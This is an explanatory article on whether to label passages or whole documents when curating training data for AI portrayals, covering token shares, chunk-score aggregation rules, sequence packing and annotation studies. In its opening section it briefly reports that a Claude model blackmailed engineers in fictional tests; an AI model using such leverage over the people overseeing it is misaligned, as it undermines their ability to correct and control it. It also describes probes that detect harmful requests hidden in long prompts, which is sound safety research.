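# Labelling passages or whole documents when only part of a long text is about AI

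## Why a passage and its document can get different labels

A language model learns from a training corpus, a large collection of web pages, forum threads, books, code and other text. Some of the people who assemble these corpora want to know which texts depict AI and how, because they may want to remove stories about murderous robots or add stories about helpful machines. A short web page on a single subject is easy to label, but a novel or long forum thread is harder because it can contain a little about AI and a lot about other things. Someone who reads only the part about AI will often label it differently from someone who has to give the whole text one label.

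Interest in these labels comes largely from a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment, which holds that language models learn expectations about how AI systems behave from their training text. A model later used as an AI assistant then tends to act in line with those expectations. If this is right, training on a lot of text about scheming machines would make a scheming assistant more likely.

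Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, warned of this in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he calls the problem still "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different amounts of such text and found effects in both directions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic suspect that science fiction taught a Claude model what to expect of AIs. That model had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on documents from Tice and colleagues. After further training in reasoning,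 the effect still showed on test questions close to those documents but faded on more realistic tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that the later stages of training will increasingly shape an AI's values, which would leave less room for stories in the corpus to do so. Sceptics need the labels too, because nobody can test the effect of removing AI text without first finding it.

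Developers can use the labels to remove flagged text from the training data (filtering) or to make a kind of text more frequent by repeating it or adding new text of the same kind (upsampling). In both cases, they have to decide how much text one label covers.

### An invented novel, thread and article

A hypothetical novel of 100,000 tokens is a family saga set in a fishing town. AI appears only in one scene of 3,000 tokens, where a robot guard at the harbour attacks a dock worker. A document's AI share is the fraction of its tokens that belong to passages about AI, so this novel's AI share is 3%.

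Two more invented examples are shorter. A forum thread on repairing outboard motors has 200 posts of about 100 tokens each. Five of the posts are about AI, so the thread's AI share is 2.5%. Two of those five praise a chatbot's advice, two say the advice nearly wrecked the user's engine, and one is a joke. An 800-token news article about a hospital's budget includes one 80-token paragraph on AI software that reads X-rays, so its AI share is 10%.

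AI share depends on where a labeller decides the passage about AI begins and ends. If the robot scene fills half of a 6,000-token chapter, marking the whole chapter instead of just the scene doubles the novel's AI share.

The fraction also shrinks as the document around the passage grows, whatever the passage contains. The AI lab Reflection had to avoid this kind of dilution when it searched its training data for leaked test questions. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the team measured how much of a test question appeared in a document, rather than how much of the document the question took up, so a long surrounding text could not hide a match. That worked because the team had the questions. Nobody has a list of every passage about AI, so the closest equivalent is to judge passages one at a time.

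### Three questions about the same text

The easiest question to answer about the novel is whether it mentions AI. It does, and so does the scene. A keyword search can answer this, and one match is enough however long the text is, so long documents are more likely to get a yes than short ones.

Deciding whether a text is about AI requires a standard for how much AI content is enough, and library cataloguers have one. The Library of Congress instruction sheet reproduced in Librarianship Studies' *Assigning and Constructing Subject Headings H 180* (2015) asks for headings that summarise the overall contents of a work, and the Library's practice is to assign a heading only for topics that make up at least 20% of it. Syracuse University's cataloguing guide, *Subject Heading*, gives the same figure. By that rule, the scene alone is about AI, but the novel is not and would need nearly seven such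 scenes to qualify. An excerpt containing the whole scene passes if it is no more than 15,000 tokens long and fails if it is longer, although the robot does the same thing in both. The 20% figure serves people who search a library catalogue, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit training data.

The answer to "How does it portray AI?" is a portrayal label, a judgment of how a text depicts AI, for example as hostile, helpful or neutral. The scene's label is "hostile". One careful labeller might also label the whole novel "hostile", because the only AI in it attacks a man. Another might choose "neutral", because 97% of the book expresses no view of AI, and a third would ask for a "not applicable" box. The thread is harder to label because its five posts portray AI differently, and a single label can't represent them all.

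| Text | Tokens | AI share | Mentions AI? | About AI, by the 20% rule? | Portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100,000 | 3% | yes | no | hostile, neutral or not applicable |
| Robot scene | 3,000 | 100% | yes | yes | hostile |
| Forum thread | 20,000 | 2.5% | yes | no | mixed |
| One post praising the chatbot | 100 | 100% | yes | yes | helpful |
| News article | 800 | 10% | yes | no | neutral |
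| X-ray paragraph | 80 | 100% | yes | yes | neutral |

Sometimes the whole document gives the more accurate label. If a later chapter of the novel instead revealed that a jealous rival had steered the harbour robot by remote control, someone who had read only the scene would still call the robot a hostile AI, while someone who had finished the book would, with better reason, call the scene a murder attempt that used a machine as the weapon.

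The choice of unit also changes precision and recall, the two numbers people use to judge a filter. Precision is the share of flagged text that belongs to the category, and recall is the share of the category that the filter flags. Reflection reports 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall for a program that looks for scanned pages on which the text-recognition software got stuck and repeated itself. That task is unrelated to AI depictions, and the page is its natural unit. Now suppose a filter flags the novel and deletes it. The flag is correct if the category is "documents that mention AI", but wrong if it is "documents about AI" by the librarians' rule. If one counts tokens, the filter caught all 3,000 about AI but also deleted 97,000 others, so its recall on this book is 100% and its precision is 3%.

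### Document, passage, training sequence, token

Different people or programs make decisions about the novel at four levels, and a label given at one level does not automatically apply at another.

A document is one item in a corpus, such as a web page, a whole forum thread or a book. Filters usually keep or drop whole documents, and the weights of the training mixture set how often each document appears in training. Tice and colleagues, for instance, replaced whole documents that their keyword list had flagged. Reflection also selects whole documents before cutting them into pieces. Its stated reason is that each document then counts as one unit of meaning, whereas sampling from the pieces would favour documents that yield more of them.

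A passage is a stretch of a document that a person can read and judge by itself, such as a paragraph, a forum post or a scene. A chunk is a piece that a program cuts so that a classifier can score it. Chunks and passages may coincide, but the program often ignores where scenes begin and end, and can cut one in the middle of a sentence. Portrayal labels make most sense for passages, but the classifier scores chunks.

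A training sequence is the fixed-length run of tokens that a model processes at once in training. Developers choose its length, the order of sequences, and whether a model predicting text from one document can use earlier text from an unrelated document in the same sequence. They make these choices for engineering reasons that have little to do with the subject of the text.

Training compares a model's predictions with the actual text one token at a time. A developer can turn off this comparison for chosen tokens, so that the model reads them without learning to predict them. This technique is called loss masking. Reflection masks the first token of every new document as a routine precaution. In principle, a developer could mask only the 3,000 tokens of the robot scene and still train the model on the rest of the novel, provided that someone had marked where the scene starts and stops.

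### What the model receives of the novel

The usual way to prepare training sequences is to join documents end to end, with a marker after each, and then cut the stream at regular intervals. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which this procedure breaks three of five documents, with lengths of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a sequence length of 8. The paper's alternative, best-fit packing, looks for combinations of documents that fill a sequence without breaking any. It breaks only the 14-token document, which is longer than a sequence. Better packing can therefore keep the news article whole, but the novel must still be split because it is too long to fit in one sequence.

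Tice and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 tokens in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. At that length, the 100,000-token novel becomes about 49 sequences, and the robot scene falls in two or three of them. If the cuts are random, the chance is about 54% for two and 46% for three. If the scene falls in two sequences, it makes up at least 46% of each. If it falls in three, it fills the middle one, and the sequences on either side share the remaining 952 tokens. The other 46 or 47 sequences contain no AI, even though a filter may have flagged the novel for its AI content.

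Pretraining sequences are gradually getting longer. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) collects the lengths that several developers used and finds that four well-known model families processed over 95% of their pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. The more recent Beam used sequences of about 16,000 tokens throughout pretraining.

| Sequence length | Example of use | Sequences the novel fills | Sequences the scene touches | AI share of a sequence that holds the whole scene |
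|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Tice and colleagues, pretraining | 49 | 2 or 3 | too short to hold it |
| 4,096 | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 | 25 | 1 or 2 | 73% |
| 8,192 | Llama 3, Olmo 3 | 13 | 1 or 2 | 37% |
| 16,384 | Tice and colleagues, midtraining | 7 | 1 or 2 | 18% |
| 65,536 | Olmo 3, long-context stage | 2 | 1 or 2 | 5% |

Somewhere between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, a sequence with the whole scene in it stops being "about AI" by the librarians' rule.

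The thread and the novel have similar shares of text about AI, but that text is concentrated in the novel and spread thinly through the thread. The thread fills about ten sequences of 2,048 tokens, and if its five AI posts lie far apart, they land in about five of them, each roughly 5% about AI. The article fits inside one sequence, with room for unrelated neighbours. Most web documents are like the article. The median document in one web corpus that Freeburg examined has 244 tokens, compared with 77,297 in a corpus of books. Splitting therefore affects a minority of documents, though very long ones. The invented novel is as long as about 400 of those median web pages.

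Cutting can also remove the context that makes a passage recognisable. Ding and colleagues give the example of a news summary that refers to "Monday morning" when the sentence establishing the day is in the previous sequence. The same could happen to the robot scene. If the word "robot" appears only in the opening lines and the cut falls just after them, the next sequence describes an attack by an unnamed "it", and neither a keyword search nor a human reader of that sequence would find any AI there.

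The novel's sequences don't have to arrive together either. Reflection cuts long documents into pieces and scatters them with a global shuffle, because a single long document could otherwise dominate several batches in a row and cause spikes in training. In this kind of pretraining, the model is trained on the scene, or half of it, with perhaps a page of fishing on either side, and never on the whole document that somebody labelled.

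This is a fair argument for labelling passages. If the remote-control twist is in another sequence, the model cannot use it while predicting the scene, so the label "hostile AI" describes the text available to the model better than the judgement of someone who has read the whole novel does. But models do connect things they learned from separate texts. Transformer describes a model trained on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When told it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. It is uncertain whether a model would make a similar connection from one plot twist in one novel.

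A document can also arrive whole late in training, because many developers finish with a shorter period of training on much longer sequences. *Olmo 3* (2025) joins and cuts documents in the usual way during pretraining and midtraining, the stage that follows it, and uses best-fit packing only for this final long-context extension. Even the extension's 65,536-token sequences are too short for the invented novel. Beam's last midtraining stage had a context of 512,000 tokens, which could fit the entire novel, so a document label would describe text the model processes in one piece. That stage covered 100 billion tokens, after 23.8 trillion in pretraining. In the stage before it, at 32,000 tokens, the packing program drops any document that is too long to fit, so the novel would have been left out whatever its label.

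## What arithmetic shows about combining chunk scores

A classifier that reads the fishing-town novel in 2,000-token chunks returns 50 scores, but someone who has to keep or drop the whole book needs one decision. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the chunk scores into a document score or decision. A few invented scores are enough to show that some common rules respond more to a document's length than to its content.

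Each score estimates the probability that a chunk is about AI. The robot scene is longer than a chunk, so it spans two or three of them. Suppose the classifier detects the scene in only one of them, perhaps because the word "robot" appears only there. That chunk scores 0.95 and the other 49 score 0.02.

### Learning from labelled documents

Much of the theory comes from drug design. *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) explains the problem with a story about a locksmith who must work out the shape of the key to a supply room. Every member of staff has a key chain with one key that opens the room, but they hand over the whole chain without saying which key it is. In drug design, the chain is a molecule and the keys are the shapes it can twist into. A molecule is active if at least one of its shapes fits the target,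 and inactive otherwise.

In multiple-instance learning, the learner receives labelled "bags" of unlabelled items, and a bag is positive exactly when it contains at least one positive item. Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, include text among its uses, with the document as the bag and its passages as the items. A corpus builder has this kind of data when annotators have marked whole documents as mentioning AI without marking where.

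*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) writes the assumption as Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ), where each y is an item's label, either 0 or 1, and Y is the bag's label. Its general method transforms each item, combines the results with a function that ignores their order, and turns the combination into a probability. The paper calls the middle step pooling, another name for an aggregation rule. Pooling can combine either the chunks' scores or their embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each chunk before it is scored.

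The best rule for combining chunk scores depends on the question. The "at least one positive item" assumption is right for "Does this document mention AI?" but wrong for "Is this document about AI?" if that answer depends on a minimum share, such as the librarians' 20%.

### Seven rules applied to the novel

In the table, pᵢ is the score of chunk i, ℓᵢ is its length in tokens and n is the number of chunks. The last column is for the same AI chunk in a text ten times as long.

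| Rule | Formula | One chunk at 0.95, 49 at 0.02 | All 50 at 0.02 | One at 0.95, 499 at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Length-weighted mean | (ℓ₁p₁ + … + ℓₙpₙ) / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the top k, with k = 3 | sum of the k highest scores / k | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Fraction above a threshold of 0.5 | number of chunks with pᵢ > 0.5 / n | 0.02 | 0 | 0.002 |
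| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Attention | a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ, with learned weights aᵢ that sum to 1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Comparing the maximum chunk score with a threshold gives the any-chunk rule, which flags a document if at least one chunk scores above the threshold. The rule catches the robot scene no matter how much fishing surrounds it. However, one chunk with a mistakenly high score is enough to flag the whole book, and the maximum doesn't distinguish this novel from one with robots on every page.

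The mean, by contrast, falls as more chunks that aren't about AI are added. With one AI chunk among n, it equals 0.02 + 0.93/n, which is 0.11 for 10 chunks and 0.04 for 50. A threshold of 0.03 would still catch the novel, but also a history of factory machinery whose chunks all score 0.04. Ilse and colleagues call the mean "definitely a bad" way to combine item scores, which is true for finding a single passage. It is still a reasonable way to estimate AI share, because the mean of accurate probabilities is the expected fraction of chunks about AI.

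Weighting by length matters when chunks follow natural boundaries and so differ in size. Suppose a program splits the 800-token hospital article into the 80-token X-ray paragraph, which scores 0.95, and two 360-token chunks, which each score 0.02. The plain mean is 0.33, while the length-weighted mean is 0.11, close to the true AI share of 10%.

Averaging only the top k scores is a compromise between the maximum and the mean. With k = 3 the novel gets 0.33, and with k = 5 it gets 0.21. If the classifier had recognised the scene in three chunks instead of one, the top-3 mean would have been 0.95, so the result depends on where the text is split. Documents with fewer than k chunks need a separate rule.

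Counting the fraction of chunks above a threshold throws away the difference between 0.51 and 0.95, but it gives a number that people can interpret. A cut-off of 20% roughly reproduces the librarians' rule, and the novel would need 10 flagged chunks to reach it. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) has a smooth relative of this rule, called noisy-and, for images of cells that experts label by what most of the cells show. It passes the mean score p̄ through an S-shaped curve σ:

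P = [σ(a(p̄ − b)) − σ(−ab)] / [σ(a(1 − b)) − σ(−ab)]

The parameter b sets where the curve rises, and a sets how steeply. With a = 10 and b = 0.2, the curve maps mean scores of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.50 to 0.06, 0.43 and 0.95.

Noisy-or, which Ilse and colleagues trace to Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997), looks the most principled. If chunks are independent, the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) is the probability that none is about AI, so 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one is. The novel gets 1 − 0.05 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 0.98. A book without any robots, whose 50 chunks all score 0.02, gets 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64.

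That 0.64 would be correct if one in fifty chunks scoring 0.02 were about AI. But classifiers rarely return exactly zero, and 0.02 is often the score a particular classifier gives to chunks that aren't about AI. To keep the noisy-or score below 0.05 for a 50-chunk book with no AI content, every chunk would have to score about 0.001 or less.

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, found this problem in speech recognition. They trained systems on recordings labelled with the speech sounds that occurred but not when they occurred. In one recording of 130 short frames, the noisy-or system gave one sound a score of about 0.02 in every frame. These scores combined to 0.93, which left little error for training to correct by raising the score of any frame. This system had an error rate above 90% when transcribing the sounds,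 compared with about 41% for a system trained with the maximum. On a separate task of tagging whole recordings with sounds such as train horns, the two methods did about equally well. A classifier can therefore label whole documents well even if its chunk scores are useless.

### Letting a model learn the weights

Attention pooling replaces fixed weights with learned ones. In the version by Ilse and colleagues, a small network gives each chunk's embedding hᵢ a relevance value sᵢ = wᵀ tanh(Vhᵢ), where training sets the numbers in w and V. The weight of the chunk is then

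aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

This second formula, called softmax, gives positive weights that sum to 1. The model uses these weights to average the embeddings, then classifies the result. The table applies the weights directly to scores instead, which is simpler and shows the same effect of length.

Ilse and colleagues cut 58 breast-tissue images into 672 small patches each and trained only on whole-image labels. Attention reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for the maximum of the patch scores and 67.2% for their mean. On colon tissue, attention reached 90.4%, the maximum 84.2% and the mean 77.2%.

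A text corpus is harder in one respect, because its documents range from one chunk to hundreds. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if relevance values can differ by at most δ, no chunk in a document of n chunks can have a weight above e^δ/n. The paper reports an average δ of about 5.7 in the language model Gemma 2B as it read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. If the robot chunk's relevance value exceeds those of the novel's other chunks by the same 5.7, it gets 86% of the weight among 50 chunks and 37% among 500. To keep 86% among 500, its lead would have to grow to 8.0.

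One remedy is to divide the relevance values by a "temperature" that falls as the input grows, which sharpens the weights. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this on tables of cards. A fixed temperature tuned for 8 cards failed from 48 cards on, and one tuned for 32 failed from 256. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked up to 364 cards, the largest size tested. Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but it does not help when the scores are slightly off, because a large enough set will contain two items whose scores differ by less than the error.

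Attention can also violate the rule that a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) built artificial data on which a model could do well in training by treating the absence of some item as a sign of a positive bag. They then reversed that clue in the test data. Five prominent neural methods, including the one by Ilse and colleagues, learned the misleading clue. A model with this flaw could learn that boats mean "not AI", and 97,000 tokens about fishing would then count against an AI label despite the robot. The older mi-Net method, which scores each item separately and takes the maximum, passed the basic test.

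Raff and Holt regard such violations as dangerous wherever the assumption is known to hold. But Foulds and Frank point out that methods that ignore the assumption have given very competitive results, even on the original musk molecules. Those results come from benchmark data, so they are weak evidence of how well a filter trained on web pages would work on novels.

When only whole documents are labelled, the combining rule also determines which chunks the classifier learns from. In a positive document, training with the maximum raises only the top-scoring chunk's score, while training with the mean raises every chunk's score and would teach the classifier to label passages about fishing as AI. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, measured the effect on ten-second recordings of vehicles and alarms. In identifying which one-second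 segments contained a sound, the system trained with the maximum had 49.0% precision and 27.7% recall, and the one trained with the mean had 36.0% precision and 48.5% recall. They preferred weighting each score by itself, (p₁² + … + pₙ²) / (p₁ + … + pₙ), which gave 45.6% precision and 42.0% recall. This formula gives 0.48 for the novel and 0.02 for the robot-free book.

### Why the any-chunk rule flags long documents

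Let f be the probability that the classifier wrongly flags a chunk that has nothing to do with AI. If its errors are independent, it gets all n chunks of an AI-free document right with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the any-chunk rule wrongly flags the document with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 1%, the rule flags about 39% of AI-free documents with 50 chunks.

The document rate stays at 1% if f is 1 − 0.99^(1/n). For 50 chunks, that is 0.02%, or one chunk in 5,000. Raising the chunk threshold can lower f to that rate, but then more chunks that really are about AI also fall below the threshold.

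The number depends on how well the classifier separates AI chunks from the rest. Assume that its raw scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for AI chunks and one for the rest, and that 90% of AI chunks and 1% of the rest score above a given threshold.

| Chunks in the document | False alarms if f = 1% | f that holds false alarms at 1% | AI chunks caught at that stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
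| 1 | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.10% | 70% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.020% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.010% | 46% |

The last column applies to a single chunk. A scene that spans several chunks is easier to detect because the classifier can flag any of them. At 50 chunks and with independent misses, the rule would find a two-chunk scene 78% of the time and a three-chunk scene 89% of the time, so the loss is mainly in short passages. If the threshold rises with document length, the same paragraph about a robot is much more likely to trigger the filter on a web page than in a book.

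The choice is starker when the category is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents contain one AI chunk, and every document has 50 chunks. At f = 1%, the rule flags about 188 of the 200 and about 3,870 others, so its precision is under 5%. At the stricter threshold, it flags about 106 of the 200 and 98 others, which raises precision to 52% but misses nearly half of the AI documents.

Requiring two flagged chunks instead of one slows the growth in false alarms as documents get longer, but doesn't stop it. At f = 1%, false alarms occur on 9% of AI-free documents with 50 chunks and 26% of those with 100. If 5% of chunks must be flagged, the false-alarm rate falls with length instead: it is 10% for a 10-chunk document, which needs one flag, 1.4% for a 50-chunk document, which needs three, and 0.3% for a 100-chunk document, which needs five. However, as a document grows, a passage of fixed size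 eventually covers too few chunks to meet the threshold. The robot scene touches two or three of the novel's 50 chunks, so it either just meets the three-flag threshold or just misses it.

An experiment on a different subject, requests for help with cyberattacks, bears on both dilution and false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes, which read a language model's internal activations and score every token. They trained most of the probes, and set the thresholds, on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of code. A probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of these requests, and one with attention missed 88%. The researchers write that attention causes too many false alarms on long inputs, but their results show no false alarms there and a great many misses, which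 is what dilution would produce.

Probes that took the plain maximum missed fewer than 2% of the long attacks, but their false alarms on harmless long prompts ranged from 2% to 82%, depending on their training. Kramár and colleagues selected a version for further work that averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest window. It missed 3% and falsely flagged 1.2%. Attention probes trained on long prompts also did well, missing 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. Both approaches can therefore work on long inputs, but a classifier tuned and tested on short texts can fail badly on long ones, and whether it misses attacks or raises false alarms depends on the rule for combining scores.

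### Errors that come together

All these false-alarm rates assume that the classifier's errors on different chunks are independent. But chunks of a real document share an author, a subject and a vocabulary, and overlapping chunks also share text. If the classifier mistakes a clockwork doll for a robot on one page, it will probably do so again on the next.

Fewer documents are falsely flagged when chunks in the same document tend to be wrong together. If all of a document's chunks are right or wrong together, the false-flag rate for documents is f, or 1%, at any length. If the novel's 50 chunks form ten runs of five, and the chunks in each run are right or wrong together, the rate is 10% instead of 39%, the same as for a document with ten independent chunks.

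But those false alarms are also concentrated in particular kinds of book. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of chunks in nine-tenths of AI-free books, and 9.1% in the remaining tenth, which are full of golems and clockwork, the average is still 1%. The any-chunk rule would then flag 14% of 50-chunk books overall, down from 39%. But it would flag 99% of the books in that tenth, so filtering with it would remove almost the entire genre.

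Correlation affects noisy-or differently, because noisy-or multiplies the same mistake into the score several times. In the speech experiment, one false alarm covered seven neighbouring frames, each scored above 0.999. Wang and colleagues calculate that the training penalty for this error would have been about 15.5 with the maximum and at least 48 with noisy-or. Because of penalties like that, the noisy-or system learned to keep nearly all its scores low.

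So nobody should set a document threshold from a chunk error rate and the independence formula. If errors cluster in the same documents, the formula gives a stricter threshold than necessary, which lowers recall. A more reliable method is to collect documents of similar length that don't discuss AI, record the highest chunk score in each, and set the threshold so that only 1% of those scores exceed it. This works however correlated the chunk errors are, as long as the sample includes the golem books.

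### Keyword rules that need two kinds of word

Keyword lists have the same problem with length. A natural way to narrow a list like that of Tice and colleagues to hostile portrayals is to require both an entity word such as "robot" and a negative word such as "destroy". If the two words can appear anywhere in the text, they may be unrelated.

Suppose entity words turn up by chance at an average rate of a per word of text, and negative words at a rate of b. In a text of L words, the probability of finding no entity word is e^(−aL), so the probability of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−aL). If the two kinds occur independently, the rule flags the text with probability

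(1 − e^(−aL))(1 − e^(−bL))

Suppose a text averages one entity word per 20,000 words, about what stray remarks like "he ate like a robot" might produce, and one negative word per 1,000. A 500-word page then has a 2.5% chance of containing an entity word and a 39% chance of containing a negative one, so the rule, which requires both, flags about 1% of such pages. It flags about 22% of 5,000-word texts and about 99% of 100,000-word books.

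For short texts the probability is close to abL², so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. Once a text is long enough that it almost certainly contains a negative word, requiring one excludes almost nothing, so a search for "hostile robots" returns nearly every long text that contains the word "robot".

Requiring the two words to be near each other helps less than one might expect. If they must fall in the same 500-word block, the book has 200 blocks, each with about a 1% chance of containing both, and the rule still flags the book 86% of the time. This falls to 22% with 50-word blocks and 9% with 20-word blocks, which are roughly a sentence long. These figures come from the any-chunk formula, with blocks in place of chunks.

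Words cluster more in real books than this model assumes. A novel that uses "robot" once tends to use it again, so at the same average rate more books will contain no entity word, and the true share of flagged books will be lower than 99%. The effect still runs in the same direction, and it also applies to rules that count words of one kind. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) flagged documents with two or more listed biology terms anywhere in them, which made up 8.42% of its pretraining documents.

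### Why portrayals are harder to combine

A text can be more or less about AI, so it makes sense to take the maximum or average of its chunks' relevance scores. Portrayal labels have no such order. If one passage scores 0.9 for "hostile" and another scores 0.8 for "friendly", the classifier was surer about the first passage, but that does not make the document more hostile than friendly.

A whole text could be labelled "hostile" if any chunk is hostile, but Foulds and Frank note that the standard assumption is asymmetric, so swapping the positive and negative labels changes its meaning. A book with one hostile passage and one friendly passage satisfies both "hostile if any passage is hostile" and "friendly if any passage is friendly". If a program can store only one label, the result will depend on which rule its author happened to put first.

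Averaging passage scores hides disagreement between passages. If each passage scores +1 when it is favourable to AI, −1 when it is unfavourable and 0 otherwise, the motor-repair thread, with two posts praising the chatbot, two complaining about it and one joke, averages 0. The hospital article, which only mentions that some software reads X-rays, also averages 0. The scale also gives −1 both to a passage about a chatbot that gives bad advice about engines and to one about a robot that attacks a dock worker, though a reader might draw very different expectations from the two.

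The score also depends on which text is averaged. The novel scores −1 averaged over its AI passages, and −0.03 averaged over all its tokens with the fishing counted as neutral. Both calculations are correct, but the second mostly measures how little of the book is about AI.

A "mixed" label is the obvious fix, but it also becomes more common as documents get longer. It would apply to any document with at least one hostile and at least one friendly passage. Foulds and Frank have a comparable case in image recognition, where a picture shows a beach if it has both a patch of sand and a patch of water, and neither is enough by itself. If each AI passage independently has a 30% chance of being hostile and a 30% chance of being friendly, 18% of documents with two AI passages are mixed, 67% of those with five and 94% of those with ten. Most long books about AI would therefore be labelled mixed,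 so the label would be of little use for telling them apart.

Order matters in stories, but the rules in the table give the same answer however the chunks are shuffled, a property that Ilse and colleagues require of a multiple-instance model. A novel in which a murderous robot becomes kind can have the same set of passage labels as one in which a kind robot becomes murderous, and so get the same combined result. If someone labelled the harbour scene before reading the later chapter, no formula can recover from that label the fact that a jealous rival had the remote control.

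### Storing passages instead of one answer

The alternative is to put off labelling the whole document and store the start, end and portrayal label that labellers or classifiers gave each passage about AI. The AI share is then the total length of these passages divided by the length of the document.

| Document | AI share | Stored passages |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 3% | one of 3,000 tokens: hostile |
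| Forum thread | 2.5% | five of 100 tokens each: two favourable, two unfavourable, one joke |
| News article | 10% | one of 80 tokens: neutral |

A reader can apply the any-chunk rule to this record to find every document that mentions AI, or follow the librarians and require a share of at least 20%. Passage labels cannot be recovered from a document label, since a reader cannot tell from a stored label of "hostile" for the novel whether the robot took up one scene or the whole plot. For stories whose endings change their meaning, an annotator who has read the whole text can add a document label alongside the passage labels.

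Errors in the passage labels carry over into the record, and they distort small shares most. If a classifier catches a fraction r of AI chunks and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, a text with a true AI share of s will appear to have a share of rs + f(1 − s). With r = 90% and f = 1%, a corpus in which 0.5% of chunks are about AI appears to have about 1.4%, nearly three times the true share. If r and f are known, one can correct the figure for a whole corpus by solving for s. In a single 50-chunk book, one flagged chunk could be a false alarm or a short passage about a robot, and somebody has to read it to find out.

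## What human annotation studies show

Developers usually check a classifier against labels from human readers, so someone has to decide how much text those readers see. A person who sees one paragraph may disagree with a person who sees the whole article, either because the rest of the article changes the paragraph's meaning or because the two would have disagreed anyway. Two studies of AI in the news show how researchers have handled this choice. The best measurements of how it affects labels come from other subjects: disturbing content in fan fiction, web search, and abuse and irony on forums.

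### News about AI, one paragraph at a time

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), first released as a preprint in 2016, is an early model for labelling portrayals of AI. It collected more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and kept only the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how closely it related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any of 15 hopes and concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or loss of control over AI.

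Fast and Horvitz had workers label paragraphs rather than whole articles or single sentences. Whole articles take a long time to read, and they expected workers to miss the relevant part too often. Single sentences can be unclear without the text around them. In one of their examples, the first sentence praises the potential of artificial intelligence and the second warns that a link with weapons could hold back "its" advancement. Someone who saw only the second sentence would not know that it was about AI. They argue that paragraphs in news articles are usually self-contained enough to avoid both problems. This is sensible, but they did not test it by having workers label the same text at all three levels. Their keyword filter also has the same weakness as single sentences, because if the warning about weapons had begun a new paragraph, the filter would have excluded it and no worker would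 have seen it.

The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

When three workers label each paragraph, researchers also have to decide how many must tick a concern before it counts. Fast and Horvitz tested this on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for it.

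| Votes required | Precision | Recall (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Recall is perfect in the first row only because nobody searched for military paragraphs that all three workers had missed. The researchers acknowledge that the real figures are lower in every row. They required only one vote because many of the concerns were rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in thirty years. Requiring a second vote would have discarded about 41% of the genuine military paragraphs. The trade-off could be different for a vaguer concern than military use, such as a lack of ethics in machines.

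Fast and Horvitz used two rules to turn paragraph labels into article labels. An article counted as expressing a hope or concern if at least one paragraph did, which is the any-chunk rule with people in place of a classifier. For attitude, they averaged the paragraph ratings and called an article optimistic if the average was above the middle of the scale and pessimistic if it was below. An article with one paragraph on killer drones and three on cancer diagnosis could therefore reasonably count both as raising a military concern and as optimistic about AI. The average covers only the paragraphs about AI, so the X-ray paragraph alone would set the attitude of the invented article on the hospital's budget.

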